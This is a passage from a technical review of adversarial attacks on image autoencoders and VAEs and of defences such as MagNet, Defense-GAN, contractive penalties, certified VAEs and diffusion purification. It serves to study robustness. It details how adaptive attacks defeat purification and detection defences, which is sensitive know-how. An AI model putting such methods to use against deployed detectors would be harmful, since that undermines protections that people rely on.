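The evidence that faint perturbations cause large damage is much better for NVAE than for DiffAE, because the attacks on DiffAE used larger budgets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the NVAE budget of 0.025 is a little below the common 8/255, while the DiffAE budget of 0.25 is about eight times 8/255 and lets every pixel change by a quarter of its full range. Attacks tailored to single images used budgets of 0.03 for NVAE and 0.08 for DiffAE, and on both models they produced clearly worse reconstructions than the older attacks did.

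GRILL shows that some earlier tests overstated the robustness of autoencoders, but it does not show by how much in studies of targeted attacks, because it maximizes damage of any kind, which is easier than producing a chosen image. None of these studies has repeated Tabacof and colleagues' experiments with an objective like GRILL's, so the near-linear trade-off could partly reflect the limits of the original attack.

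### Worst-case bounds for small autoencoders

For a very small network, one can avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving a bound on the reconstruction error. In *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, Böing, Roy and colleagues do this with a method called QUGA. They write every neuron as an arithmetic constraint and add constraints that confine the input to a chosen region. A constraint solver then either finds an input in that region whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold or proves that there is none. Repeating this with different thresholds narrows down the largest possible error in the region to any desired accuracy.

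They tested autoencoders with 35 inputs, five hidden neurons and 35 outputs on short stretches of synthetic sine waves and heartbeat recordings. They also drew random inputs from the same regions, and the largest error among these underestimated the worst case by 13% to 40%.

For the heartbeats, the region contained every input within 0.25 of a typical recording at each time point. An autoencoder that removed the deviation perfectly would have an error of at most 0.25. The worst-case errors were between 0.77 and 1.45, three to six times as large, though some of this may be ordinary error on the typical recording. Böing and colleagues proved that the autoencoder would keep two types of heartbeat apart in one of four time windows, but could not rule out that it would confuse them in the other three.

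The region extends equally in all 35 directions, so it includes inputs both on and off the data manifold, and the method covers them all without relying on gradients. But its worst-case running time grows exponentially, and it could not handle even MNIST. The VAEs in the other studies have no comparable check on whether an attack found the worst perturbation.

### Whether the altered images left the manifold

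None of these studies checked whether the successful inputs were off the data manifold. They reported the length of the perturbation and the change in the code or the reconstruction. They did not compare the gain in tangent and normal directions, or test whether removing the normal part of the perturbation restores the reconstruction.

A control experiment by Kos and colleagues comes closest to testing whether leaving the manifold is enough to cause a failure. They added random noise to MNIST digits, matching the size of one of their attacks, and the reconstructions did not change significantly. If the digits have an intrinsic dimension of at most 13, over 98% of the squared length of random noise lies off the manifold. So a step off the manifold in a random direction was harmless, and the attacks must have found unusual directions. The linear autoencoder shows how random noise can be harmless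 while attacks succeed, since only a few of its off-manifold directions affected the code.

Some attacks probably moved the image partly along the manifold. The altered house numbers that looked like zeros are clear examples, since they had become more like real images of the target digit. This is more likely when the attack can change the image more, because the most efficient change toward the target's code may then include some of the target's visible features.

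Kuzina and colleagues used NVAE to compute anomaly scores for their altered faces, with a variant of the VAE loss that put the prior in place of the encoder's distribution at some levels of the code. The altered faces scored as more anomalous than real ones, whichever levels were replaced. This doesn't establish that the altered faces were off the manifold, though they may well have been. The score includes the reconstruction error, and the attack was meant to make the reconstruction differ from the input. A successful attack would therefore tend to raise the score even if the altered face were a natural image. A separate model, trained on the same faces but not under attack, would have given better evidence.

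Untargeted attacks may cause both the encoder and the decoder to fail. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use an autoencoder's reconstruction error to recognize AI-generated images. The attack pushes an image's code as far as possible from its original position. The paper's intuition is that leaving the data manifold changes the code most, and that the decoder then has more trouble reconstructing the image. If so, the encoder and decoder versions of the argument would both apply, because an unfamiliar image would produce an unfamiliar code. In a successful targeted attack on the code, by contrast, the decoder receives nearly the same code as it would for a real image and correctly produces that image, so the failure is entirely in the encoder.

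## Autoencoders trained to correct inputs off the manifold

The VAEs in the attack studies were trained only on real images. Some autoencoders also train on inputs slightly off the data manifold and learn to return them to it. The second premise of the manifold argument, that training constrains the model only on the manifold, is false for these autoencoders. If the vulnerability comes from a lack of training data off the manifold, they should be more robust than the VAEs.

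### Sending each input to the nearest point

An ideal autoencoder of this kind would send every input to the nearest point on the data manifold. Suppose an image x lies on the manifold and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The manifold point nearest to x + δ is at most ‖δ‖ away from it, because x is that close. The reconstruction is therefore at most 2‖δ‖ from x. This bound holds in any number of dimensions, so a large codimension does not by itself make an autoencoder vulnerable.

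Images that start off the manifold are harder to protect. If the manifold is a circle of radius 1 and an input lies near its centre, all points on the circle are almost equally close, and a tiny step can send the reconstruction to the opposite side. The reach τ of a manifold is the largest distance within which every input has a single nearest point. For this circle τ is 1, because the centre is the only point with a tie. Herbert Federer proved in *Curvature Measures* (1959) that for inputs within a distance r of the manifold, with r smaller than τ, the gain of the nearest-point map is at most

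τ / (τ − r).

Inputs inside the circle attain this bound. Those at a distance r from it lie on a circle of radius 1 − r, and moving them outward to the manifold multiplies small gaps between them by 1/(1 − r). This factor is 1.11 at r = 0.1 and 10 at r = 0.9.

Hauschultz, Detlefsen and colleagues (2022), in *Is an encoder within reach?*, tested whether real images are close enough for this kind of guarantee. For a given decoder, the best encoder picks the code whose output is nearest to the input, so the relevant surface is the set of all the decoder's outputs. They measured its reach locally. At a point x on the surface, the local reach is the smallest value, over all other points y on the surface, of

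‖x − y‖² / 2‖n‖,

where n is the part of y − x at right angles to the surface. It is small where the surface bends sharply or folds back near itself. Hauschultz and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder with 128 code coordinates on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels. For almost all of the validation images, the distance between the image and its reconstruction was greater than the local reach.

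Federer's bound therefore does not apply to these images. The result does not show that the encoder is steep near them, because some may have a single nearest point and the study included no attacks on the model. But if an image is at distance e from the surface, a perturbation δ can move its reconstruction under the nearest-point map by as much as 2e + 2‖δ‖, and for blurry reconstructions e is far larger than the size of an invisible perturbation.

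Hauschultz and colleagues also added a training penalty for reconstruction errors larger than the local reach. On 5,000 MNIST images, the penalty brought many more images within their local reach and only slightly increased the reconstruction error. The method is too slow for large models.

Some steepness is unavoidable if the code has too few coordinates. If a single number must describe each point on the unit circle, any continuous encoder gives the same number to some pair of opposite points. Both then have the same reconstruction, which is at least 1 away from one of them. *Why should autoencoders work?* (2023) proves more generally that, for a broad class of data sets, the largest reconstruction error is at least the data set's reach. The badly reconstructed part can be small, but only if the autoencoder changes rapidly there. This failure happens on the manifold, and an extra code coordinate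 can prevent it, since two numbers are enough to describe the circle.

An autoencoder can also be an exact projection without mapping each input to the nearest point on the manifold. *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) builds on a design by Otto and colleagues in which encoding a decoder output always returns the code that produced it, so a second reconstruction changes nothing. The two-dimensional example with encoder x₁ + a·x₂ has the same property for every value of a, even when its gain is about 100.

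### Training on noisy inputs

A denoising autoencoder learns the correction from examples, by reconstructing a clean image x from a copy x̃ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Under squared error, the best possible output is the average of all clean images that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability. This average equals

x̃ + σ² ∇ log p(x̃),

where p is the probability density of the noisy images. The gradient points toward inputs that are more probable, which near a manifold generally means back toward it. Pascal Vincent linked denoising autoencoders to this gradient in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* (2011). Alain and Bengio (2014), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, showed that for small noise the result does not depend on a particular network design. Diffusion models,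 which generate images by removing noise in steps, train on the same objective at many noise levels.

The Jacobian of this ideal denoiser is the covariance of the clean image given x̃, divided by σ². The gain is therefore high only in directions where the clean image remains uncertain given the noisy input. For data on a flat subspace, the gain is zero in every direction normal to the subspace.

Suppose instead that the data are two points on a line, −1 and 1, and σ is 0.1. The ideal output is tanh(100x̃). An input of 0.1 is nine tenths of the way from 1 to the midpoint, but its output is still 1 to eight decimal places. The gain is 100 at the midpoint, where the input is equally likely to have come from either point.

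A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser, and its average response to random noise can hide a direction in which it strongly amplifies perturbations. For small noise with variance σ² in each dimension, the average squared change in the output is σ² times the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian. Suppose a CIFAR-10 autoencoder has a gain of 50 in one off-manifold direction and zero in all others. Its root-mean-square gain for noise spread over all 3,072 dimensions is 50/√3072, or about 0.90. Random noise would shrink slightly on average, even though an attacker could choose a perturbation that the network amplifies fifty times.

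Training would still penalize that gain, because the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, including the worst one. It would penalize a steep response that begins further out much less. With σ = 0.1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, but its component in any one chosen direction exceeds 0.5 only about once in 3.5 million samples. An attacker can put a perturbation of length 0.5 entirely in that direction. The perturbed image is much closer to the original than the noisy training images are, but it lies in a region that training almost never covers.

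This limits what noise can do, but its benefit can still be large, as it was for the Squiggles classifier.

### Penalizing the encoder's sensitivity

Rifai and colleagues introduced a method without noise in *Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2011). Their loss adds

λ‖J(x)‖²

for each training image x, where J is the encoder's Jacobian and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Like other constraints on an autoencoder, the penalty mainly suppresses the response to changes off the manifold. The square root of this sum, called the Frobenius norm, is never smaller than the largest singular value. A small penalty therefore guarantees a small worst-case local gain at that image.

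The guarantee covers only very small steps from the training images. Because the scale of the codes is arbitrary, the penalty can also be lowered just by shrinking them, and making them all ten times smaller cuts it a hundredfold. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by using the encoder's weights, transposed, in the decoder. Alain and Bengio instead penalized the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, which has nearly the same effect as denoising training with small noise.

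*Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020) uses a closely related penalty to defend against attacks. It argues that such penalties suit autoencoders better than classifiers, because a classifier's output has to change abruptly from one label to another. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), double backpropagation makes autoencoders much more robust without harming reconstruction. But *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* reports that penalizing the encoder's Jacobian made VAEs worse as generative models. Both findings can be true because a VAE has to match its prior as well as reconstruct its inputs.

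### Robustness margins for VAEs

The same paper proposes a definition of robustness that allows for the random code. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original reconstruction, the one decoded from the unperturbed mean code. The robustness margin is the length below which this holds for every perturbation. To a first approximation, the margin is at least

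σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the code coordinates, ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when there is no attack. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability to a number of standard deviations. If p is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2, so with σ_min = 0.1 and ‖J‖ = 0.5 the margin is at least 0.4.

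The bound assumes the worst possible decoder. A perturbation of length 0.4 moves the mean code by at most 0.2, or two standard deviations. If 97.7% of the codes were safe before, at least half remain safe. The calculation is exact only while the perturbation stays within a region where the encoder is linear.

To test the role of code noise, the researchers trained VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to σ. The measured margin grew with the constant. Models with more code noise also kept the original digit more probable after random noise and after attacks designed to do maximum damage. A larger β in a β-VAE also increased the margin, by raising σ and lowering ‖J‖. Neither remedy gives the encoder examples off the data manifold, so the vulnerability can be reduced without them.

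However, a model can also be r-robust because it reconstructs poorly. A decoder that produced the same grey blur for every input would be r-robust to any perturbation. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) measured how much a larger β worsens reconstruction. On MNIST, the squared reconstruction error rose from 579 at β = 1 to 824 at β = 2 and 2,499 at β = 10. This may be why a larger β looks protective when measured by r-robustness, although targeted attacks on β-VAEs still worked.

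Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, built a strict guarantee into the network. They kept each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that it cannot lengthen a change, and used an activation function with the same property. Multiplying each of the L layers by M^(1/L) then gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most M. If the decoder's constant is a, the constant of the encoder's mean is b, and the code noise σ is fixed, the margin is at least

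√((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

Within this margin, the reconstruction changes by at most r with probability greater than ε. A second bound, based on a different inequality, is sometimes tighter. The MNIST experiments used r = 8 and ε = 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.22 if both constants are 5, and 0.05 if both are 10.

The guarantee covers every input and every attack, but it is weak. Two random MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart, so a change of 8 could almost replace one digit with another. Two constants of 5 also allow a combined gain of 25.

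The constrained VAEs had larger margins than guaranteed and, on average, larger than those of a standard VAE. The constraint was useful only for constants between about 5 and 10. Below that range the reconstructions were too poor, and above it the models were no more robust than a standard VAE. The constraint limits the gain along the manifold as well as away from it, which probably explains some of the loss in reconstruction quality. Because it limits both, its success shows that high gain matters but not that the harmful gain is in the normal directions.

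### Overlapping codes and several levels

Willetts and colleagues attribute the vulnerability partly to codes that work like a lookup table. If the code has almost no noise, a VAE can give neighbouring codes to unrelated images and still reconstruct each one correctly. A small change in the code can then produce a different image, and an attacker can also exploit the gaps between codes. To prevent this, they make the code distributions of different images overlap.

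Willetts and colleagues used the β-TCVAE, which adds a penalty on the total correlation of the codes. Total correlation is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes over the whole data set and the distribution the codes would have if their coordinates were independent. Other researchers had designed the penalty for disentangling, which means making each code coordinate represent one factor, such as hair colour. Willetts and colleagues found that the extra robustness did not come from better disentangling. The penalty increased the code noise, and it harmed reconstruction less than a larger β did in an ordinary β-VAE.

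Their Seatbelt-VAE applies the penalty to the top level of a hierarchical VAE and gives the decoder the codes from every level. In an earlier design, the decoder saw only the bottom level, and the penalty did not provide the same robustness. They suspect that an attacker could defeat that design by changing the bottom level alone.

On pictures of chairs and faces, the strongest penalty made the loss that the attacker tries to minimize about ten million times larger for a four-level Seatbelt-VAE. That loss mostly measures distance between codes. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which measures how far the output is from the attacker's goal, only doubled.

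They also attacked the codes and measured the accuracy of a classifier that read them.

| Model | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE was the most accurate under attack on both data sets, though on CIFAR-10 it was nine points less accurate than the VAE on unaltered images. On CelebA, strong penalties removed facial details from the β-TCVAE's reconstructions, while the Seatbelt-VAE preserved more of them.

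The benefit for single-level models may not be general. Kuzina and colleagues attacked β-TCVAEs with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and scored the similarity between the reconstructions before and after the attack. On MNIST, the β-TCVAE and an ordinary VAE both scored 0.70. On Fashion-MNIST, the β-TCVAE scored 0.52 and the VAE scored 0.59. These attacks had no target image, so a model that resists targeted attacks may still be vulnerable to untargeted ones.

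### Smooth and self-consistent encoders

A more direct remedy is to train the encoder on attacked images. During training, the method in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* searches for a perturbation that changes an image's code as much as possible, then trains the encoder to give the original and altered images similar codes. The encoder therefore trains on the worst off-manifold inputs the search can find.

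Cemgil and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, the autoencoding VAE or AVAE, which needs no attacks during training. It encodes an image to z, decodes z, and encodes the result to get a second code z′. The loss then includes a penalty proportional to

‖z′ − ρz‖² / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is slightly below 1. At ρ = 0.975, the value in their main experiment, the penalty treats differences of about 0.22 per coordinate as normal.

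They tested the encoders on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, by attacking a linear classifier that identified the digit from the image's code. The attacks had L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures image quality (lower is better).

| Encoder | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
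| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1× | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4× | 13.01 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4× | 11.72 |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5× | 15.46 |
| VAE, then self-consistency training | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5× | 12.44 |

The smooth encoder trained at an attack budget of 0.1 was almost as accurate at that budget as without an attack, but it failed almost completely at 0.2. Training at 0.2 fixed this. The result fits the second premise well, because the encoder was reliable only as far from the data as its training examples reached.

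The AVAE's robustness is harder to explain in this way because it never trained on attacked images. It may be robust because its encoder has to give an image and its reconstruction nearly the same code, even though the two differ by the reconstruction error. Self-consistency alone cannot be the full explanation, because the two-dimensional example with a gain of 100 is also perfectly self-consistent. In the last row of the table, training a finished VAE further only on images from its own decoder raised accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 5.8% to 72.8%.

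The AVAE's FID was worse than the ordinary VAE's, but its squared reconstruction error was almost the same, at 1,372 compared with 1,369. Kuzina and colleagues measured an error of 261 for their own VAE on ColorMNIST and suspected a mistake in the published figures, so the AVAE's effect on reconstruction quality is unclear.

On CelebA, with a budget of 0.1, classifiers using the AVAE's codes kept an accuracy of 91.5% for moustaches and 85.2% for baldness. But few faces in the dataset have either feature, so a classifier can score well by nearly always predicting that the feature is absent. The codes were not robust for smiling and lipstick, which are much more evenly split. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 3.6% for smiling and from 81.0% to 7.3% for lipstick.

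### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina and colleagues corrected a VAE's codes at test time without changing the VAE. The decoder and prior determine the true posterior, the probability of each code z given an image x, which is proportional to p(x|z)p(z). The encoder only approximates this posterior. Their method starts from the encoder's code for the attacked image and runs a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps, that moves toward codes with high posterior probability. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of that probability to make efficient steps.

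The decoder turns a probable code into something close to the input. If the decoder's output noise is small, the most probable code is nearly the one whose output is nearest to the input, so the chain approximates the ideal nearest-point map, with the decoder's outputs as the manifold.

The paper proves a lemma that the KL divergence between the true posteriors of the original and attacked images shrinks faster than the length of the perturbation. But the same is true of any smooth family of distributions, including those of a vulnerable encoder, so the lemma does not show that the true posterior is more stable. The geometric argument for its stability is stronger. A perturbation at right angles to the decoder's surface adds nearly the same amount to the squared distance from every nearby output, so it hardly affects which output is nearest.

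The table compares an ordinary VAE with the same VAE after correction. Similarity again measures how closely the reconstruction of the attacked image matches that of the original, and accuracy is how often a linear classifier correctly identifies the digit or garment from the code.

| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, budget 0.2 | 0.36 → 0.76 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.90 |
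| Accuracy, budget 0.1 | 8% → 25% | 0% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Accuracy, no attack | 90% → 76% | 78% → 56% | 100% → 42% |
| Squared reconstruction error, no attack | 579 → 478 | 814 → 764 | 261 → 206 |

On MNIST and ColorMNIST, the correction restored much of the original reconstruction. The decoder could still produce the right image, and the attacked input still contained enough information to find it, so the main fault was in the encoder. This is strong evidence for the encoder version of the manifold argument, although the study did not measure how much of each perturbation was off the manifold.

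The correction also improved reconstructions of unaltered images, but it made classifying them much less accurate, probably because the classifier learned from the encoder's mean codes and the chain moves the codes elsewhere. The method is also slow. With 500 steps, the time per image rose from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds on MNIST, and from 0.4 to 32 seconds for NVAE on CelebA.

Kuzina and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that took the Markov chain into account. It did little damage at small budgets. At budgets of 0.6 or more, where each pixel could change by over half its range, it began to change the digit itself, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. An attack that ignored the chain only added more and more noise. One would expect this if the correction removes off-manifold changes and leaves the attacker only changes along the manifold. But the chain's random steps also make gradients unreliable,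 so the adaptive attack may have missed better perturbations. GRILL's adaptive attack later did considerable damage to NVAE despite a sampling defence.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) returns to training on attacked images. It trains the encoder of a pretrained VAE on adversarial perturbations, with an extra term that preserves the original code space. It reports better image quality as well as greater robustness, so robust VAEs may not have to lose quality as earlier ones did.

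## Autoencoders used to protect classifiers

If adversarial images lie off the data manifold, as the manifold argument claims, a model that has learned the manifold could detect them or move them back onto it before classification. From 2017 onward, researchers built several defences of this kind, and others broke most of them.

An autoencoder defence can fail because the attacker fools the autoencoder into passing on a bad image. It can also fail when the altered image already lies on the learned manifold, so the defence correctly leaves it alone and the classifier still misclassifies it. Only the first failure supports the manifold argument for encoders, since the second is evidence about the classifier.

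### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, reasoned that a classifier fails on images far from the manifold because it has no option to reject them, and on images near the manifold because it generalizes poorly there. Their defence deals with both cases, using autoencoders that they trained without any adversarial images:

1. A detector reconstructs the image and rejects it if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Ordinary images set the threshold. On MNIST, each detector may wrongly reject at most 0.1% of them.
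2. On CIFAR-10, further detectors run the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction. They reject the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.
3. A reformer, which is also an autoencoder, reconstructs any image that passes, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. They counted a result as correct if MagNet either rejected the altered image or labelled it correctly. On MNIST, MagNet was correct on over 99% of altered images under nine of ten attacks and on 92.0% under the tenth. On CIFAR-10, it was correct on 76.3% to 100%, depending on the attack. With MagNet, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

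Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knew the reformer's weights could fool it every time. They therefore proposed training several different autoencoders and choosing one at random, which raised accuracy from zero to 80% against an attacker who did not know the weights.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated this version too, without access to the defender's weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier through all of them and stayed below every detection threshold. These perturbations also worked on the defender's autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, a network that learns to turn adversarial images back into the clean originals. The table gives the average L2 length of a successful perturbation.

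| Defence | Data | Length, no defence | Length, with defence | Success rate with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 100% |

These attacks could work without MagNet's reformer amplifying the perturbation. If the reformer let through 73% of a perturbation's length on MNIST, or 67% on CIFAR-10, the classifier would receive as much distortion as it takes to fool it undefended. A true projection onto a manifold of about 13 dimensions would have removed nearly all of an off-manifold perturbation, but MagNet's autoencoders were far from such a projection. The MNIST reformer has 588 values at its narrowest point, compared with 784 input pixels. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no narrow layer, so little besides faint noise during training discouraged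 it from copying its input. The attack on MagNet is therefore only weak evidence of a steep response off the manifold.

APE-GAN provides better evidence. On average, the adversarial images were 4.3 away from the originals, but the restored images were 5.8 away. The network also made faint lines in the adversarial images more pronounced. Carlini and Wagner did not report how far the network moves an unaltered image, so some of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error. Still, the network made the images worse when it was meant to repair them. It had trained on adversarial images from one simple single-step attack, so the stronger attack probably produced images in regions its training had not covered.

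### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, did without an encoder. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator G turns random codes into images that a second network tries to tell from real ones. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the code z that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖²,

and gives G(z) to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best result. It approximates the ideal nearest-point map, with the generator's outputs as the manifold.

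On MNIST, attacks that used full knowledge of the defence left accuracy between 91.6% and 98.9%, depending on the classifier and the attack. Without the defence, accuracy was between 1.7% and 33.1%. However, accuracy under attack fell beyond a certain number of search steps, because a closer fit to the altered image also reproduced some of the perturbation. The generator's range, the set of all its outputs, therefore included images that contained part of the perturbation.

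Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, asked what would happen if the search were perfect. They looked for codes whose output was close to the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, since it is already in the generator's range. They found such an image for every digit they attacked. The average L2 distance from the original was about 2.1, or 1.46 times the 1.45 needed to fool an undefended classifier.

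This is a failure of the classifier, on images that the defence handles as intended. It counts against the view that an image must leave the manifold to fool a classifier, though it provides no evidence about encoders. However, the learned manifold is only an estimate of the real one, as in the on-manifold attacks of Stutz and colleagues.

The real Defense-GAN was harder to attack than a version with a perfect search. Its search is imprecise and often moves an image that is already in the generator's range, which makes the attack fail. The original tests had also relied on nearly useless gradients, computed through all the search steps. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could submit a picture of a different digit, so the success rate should have been 100%, but one attack succeeded on under 5% of images for the strongest model.

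Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by running the defence normally but computing the gradient as if the defence returned its input unchanged. This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%. The same approach worked better on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to look for a more probable image close to the input. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%, compared with the 46% its designers reported. The approximation is reasonable only because these defences return an image close to their input, which also makes it likely that part of the perturbation survives. Neither result shows whether the defence was fooled or was right to keep the altered image.

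### Reconstruction error as a measure of distance

MagNet's first detector relies on reconstruction error to measure how far an image is from the data manifold. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the error can be zero at any distance from the data. Suppose all the data lie on a diagonal line, at points (α, α) with α between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs them perfectly also reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, because that point lies on the same line. They gave a similar example for a simple nonlinear autoencoder, and observed such failures in larger ones.

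Reconstruction error can also exaggerate the distance. In the linear autoencoder with leftover weights, adding an off-manifold perturbation n to a data point changes the reconstruction by BAn, which lies in the data subspace and is therefore at right angles to n. The squared error is then

‖n‖² + ‖BAn‖²,

although the input is only ‖n‖ away from the subspace. The more a perturbation disturbs the autoencoder, the larger the error. A detector should therefore catch an attack that makes the autoencoder produce a completely different image. But an attacker who only wants to change a classifier's label has no need to do that.

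A more practical difficulty is that the effect of a small perturbation can be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in reconstruction error. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used had an average error of 7.9, while their attack needed a perturbation of only 0.30. If the perturbation is at right angles to the existing error and the reconstruction does not change, the total error rises to √(7.9² + 0.3²), or about 7.906. No threshold could detect this increase of less than 0.1%, because the errors of ordinary images vary by much more. An autoencoder with more code coordinates would have a smaller baseline error, but it would also reproduce the perturbation better.

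*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) tries to make the reconstruction error more informative by linking it to the predicted label. In a capsule network, each class has a group of neurons, called a capsule, that represents the appearance of an object of that class. The detector reconstructs the image from the predicted class's capsule alone. If an attack makes the network label a 4 as a 9, the reconstruction should look like a 9 and match the input poorly. The detector flags any image whose error is above the 95th percentile for ordinary images.

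They then designed a reconstructive attack against their own detector. It alternates between steps that change the label and steps that reduce the reconstruction error. The table shows how often an attack both changed the label and escaped detection. The convolutional network reconstructs the image from all the neurons in a late layer, whatever the predicted class.

| Data | Network | Ordinary attack | Reconstructive attack |
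|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule | 0% | 37.9% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule | 51% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 34% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | Capsule | 68% | 97.5% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 92% | 99.9% |

Perfect detection of an ordinary attack on MNIST therefore did not show that the detector would withstand an adaptive attack. But many of the altered house numbers that fooled the capsule network had come to look like the target digit. In those cases the low error was arguably correct, since the image had moved toward real images of that digit. Qin and colleagues found that the altered images for the convolutional networks still looked like the originals.

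Adversarial images may be easier to detect from a classifier's internal activations than from the images themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained separate autoencoders on the activations at several layers of a classifier. The reconstruction error grew with the size of the perturbation, and it usually separated altered images from ordinary ones best in the last layers. Images from stronger attacks looked normal for several layers before they diverged, probably because each layer can amplify a difference it receives from the layer before.

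An unusual activation in a late layer may reflect only the classifier's steep response, which the attack exploits, so it does not prove that the image was far from the data manifold. Wójcik and colleagues also used standard attacks, which are not designed to keep the reconstruction error low.

A natural-looking reconstruction is not good evidence of a successful repair. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) fed images of random pixels to autoencoders trained on MNIST digits. Autoencoders with few code coordinates often turned this noise into recognizable digits. Those with more produced character-like shapes, and all the images from one kind of noise gave the same shape. That shape changed when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start or changed the number of code coordinates, so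 training on digits had evidently not determined the output this far from the data. Judging by the Jacobians, the codes also seemed to differ from those of real digits, even when the output looked like a digit. Random pixels are much further from the manifold than any adversarial image, so the experiment does not measure how steeply the autoencoder responds near the manifold.

### Diffusion purification

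Diffusion models learn to remove noise at many levels, so they should be better than MagNet's autoencoders at moving an altered image back toward the data. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one in a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise ε,

√α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where α falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, with fresh randomness at each step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The choice of noise level is a compromise. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the image.

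Nie and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images decreases as the noise increases, making the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. But no random processing that treats both kinds alike can increase this divergence. The theorem does not establish that DiffPure adds enough noise to hide a perturbation.

A rough calculation suggests that it does not. With the standard noise schedule, DiffPure's main setting for CIFAR-10 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with denoising autoencoders, the noise has no larger a standard deviation along any single direction, so a perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 is about ten standard deviations long in its own direction. The noise hides the perturbation from a person, but the denoiser still has to remove it.

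They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when DiffPure adds no noise and leaves the image unchanged. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments.

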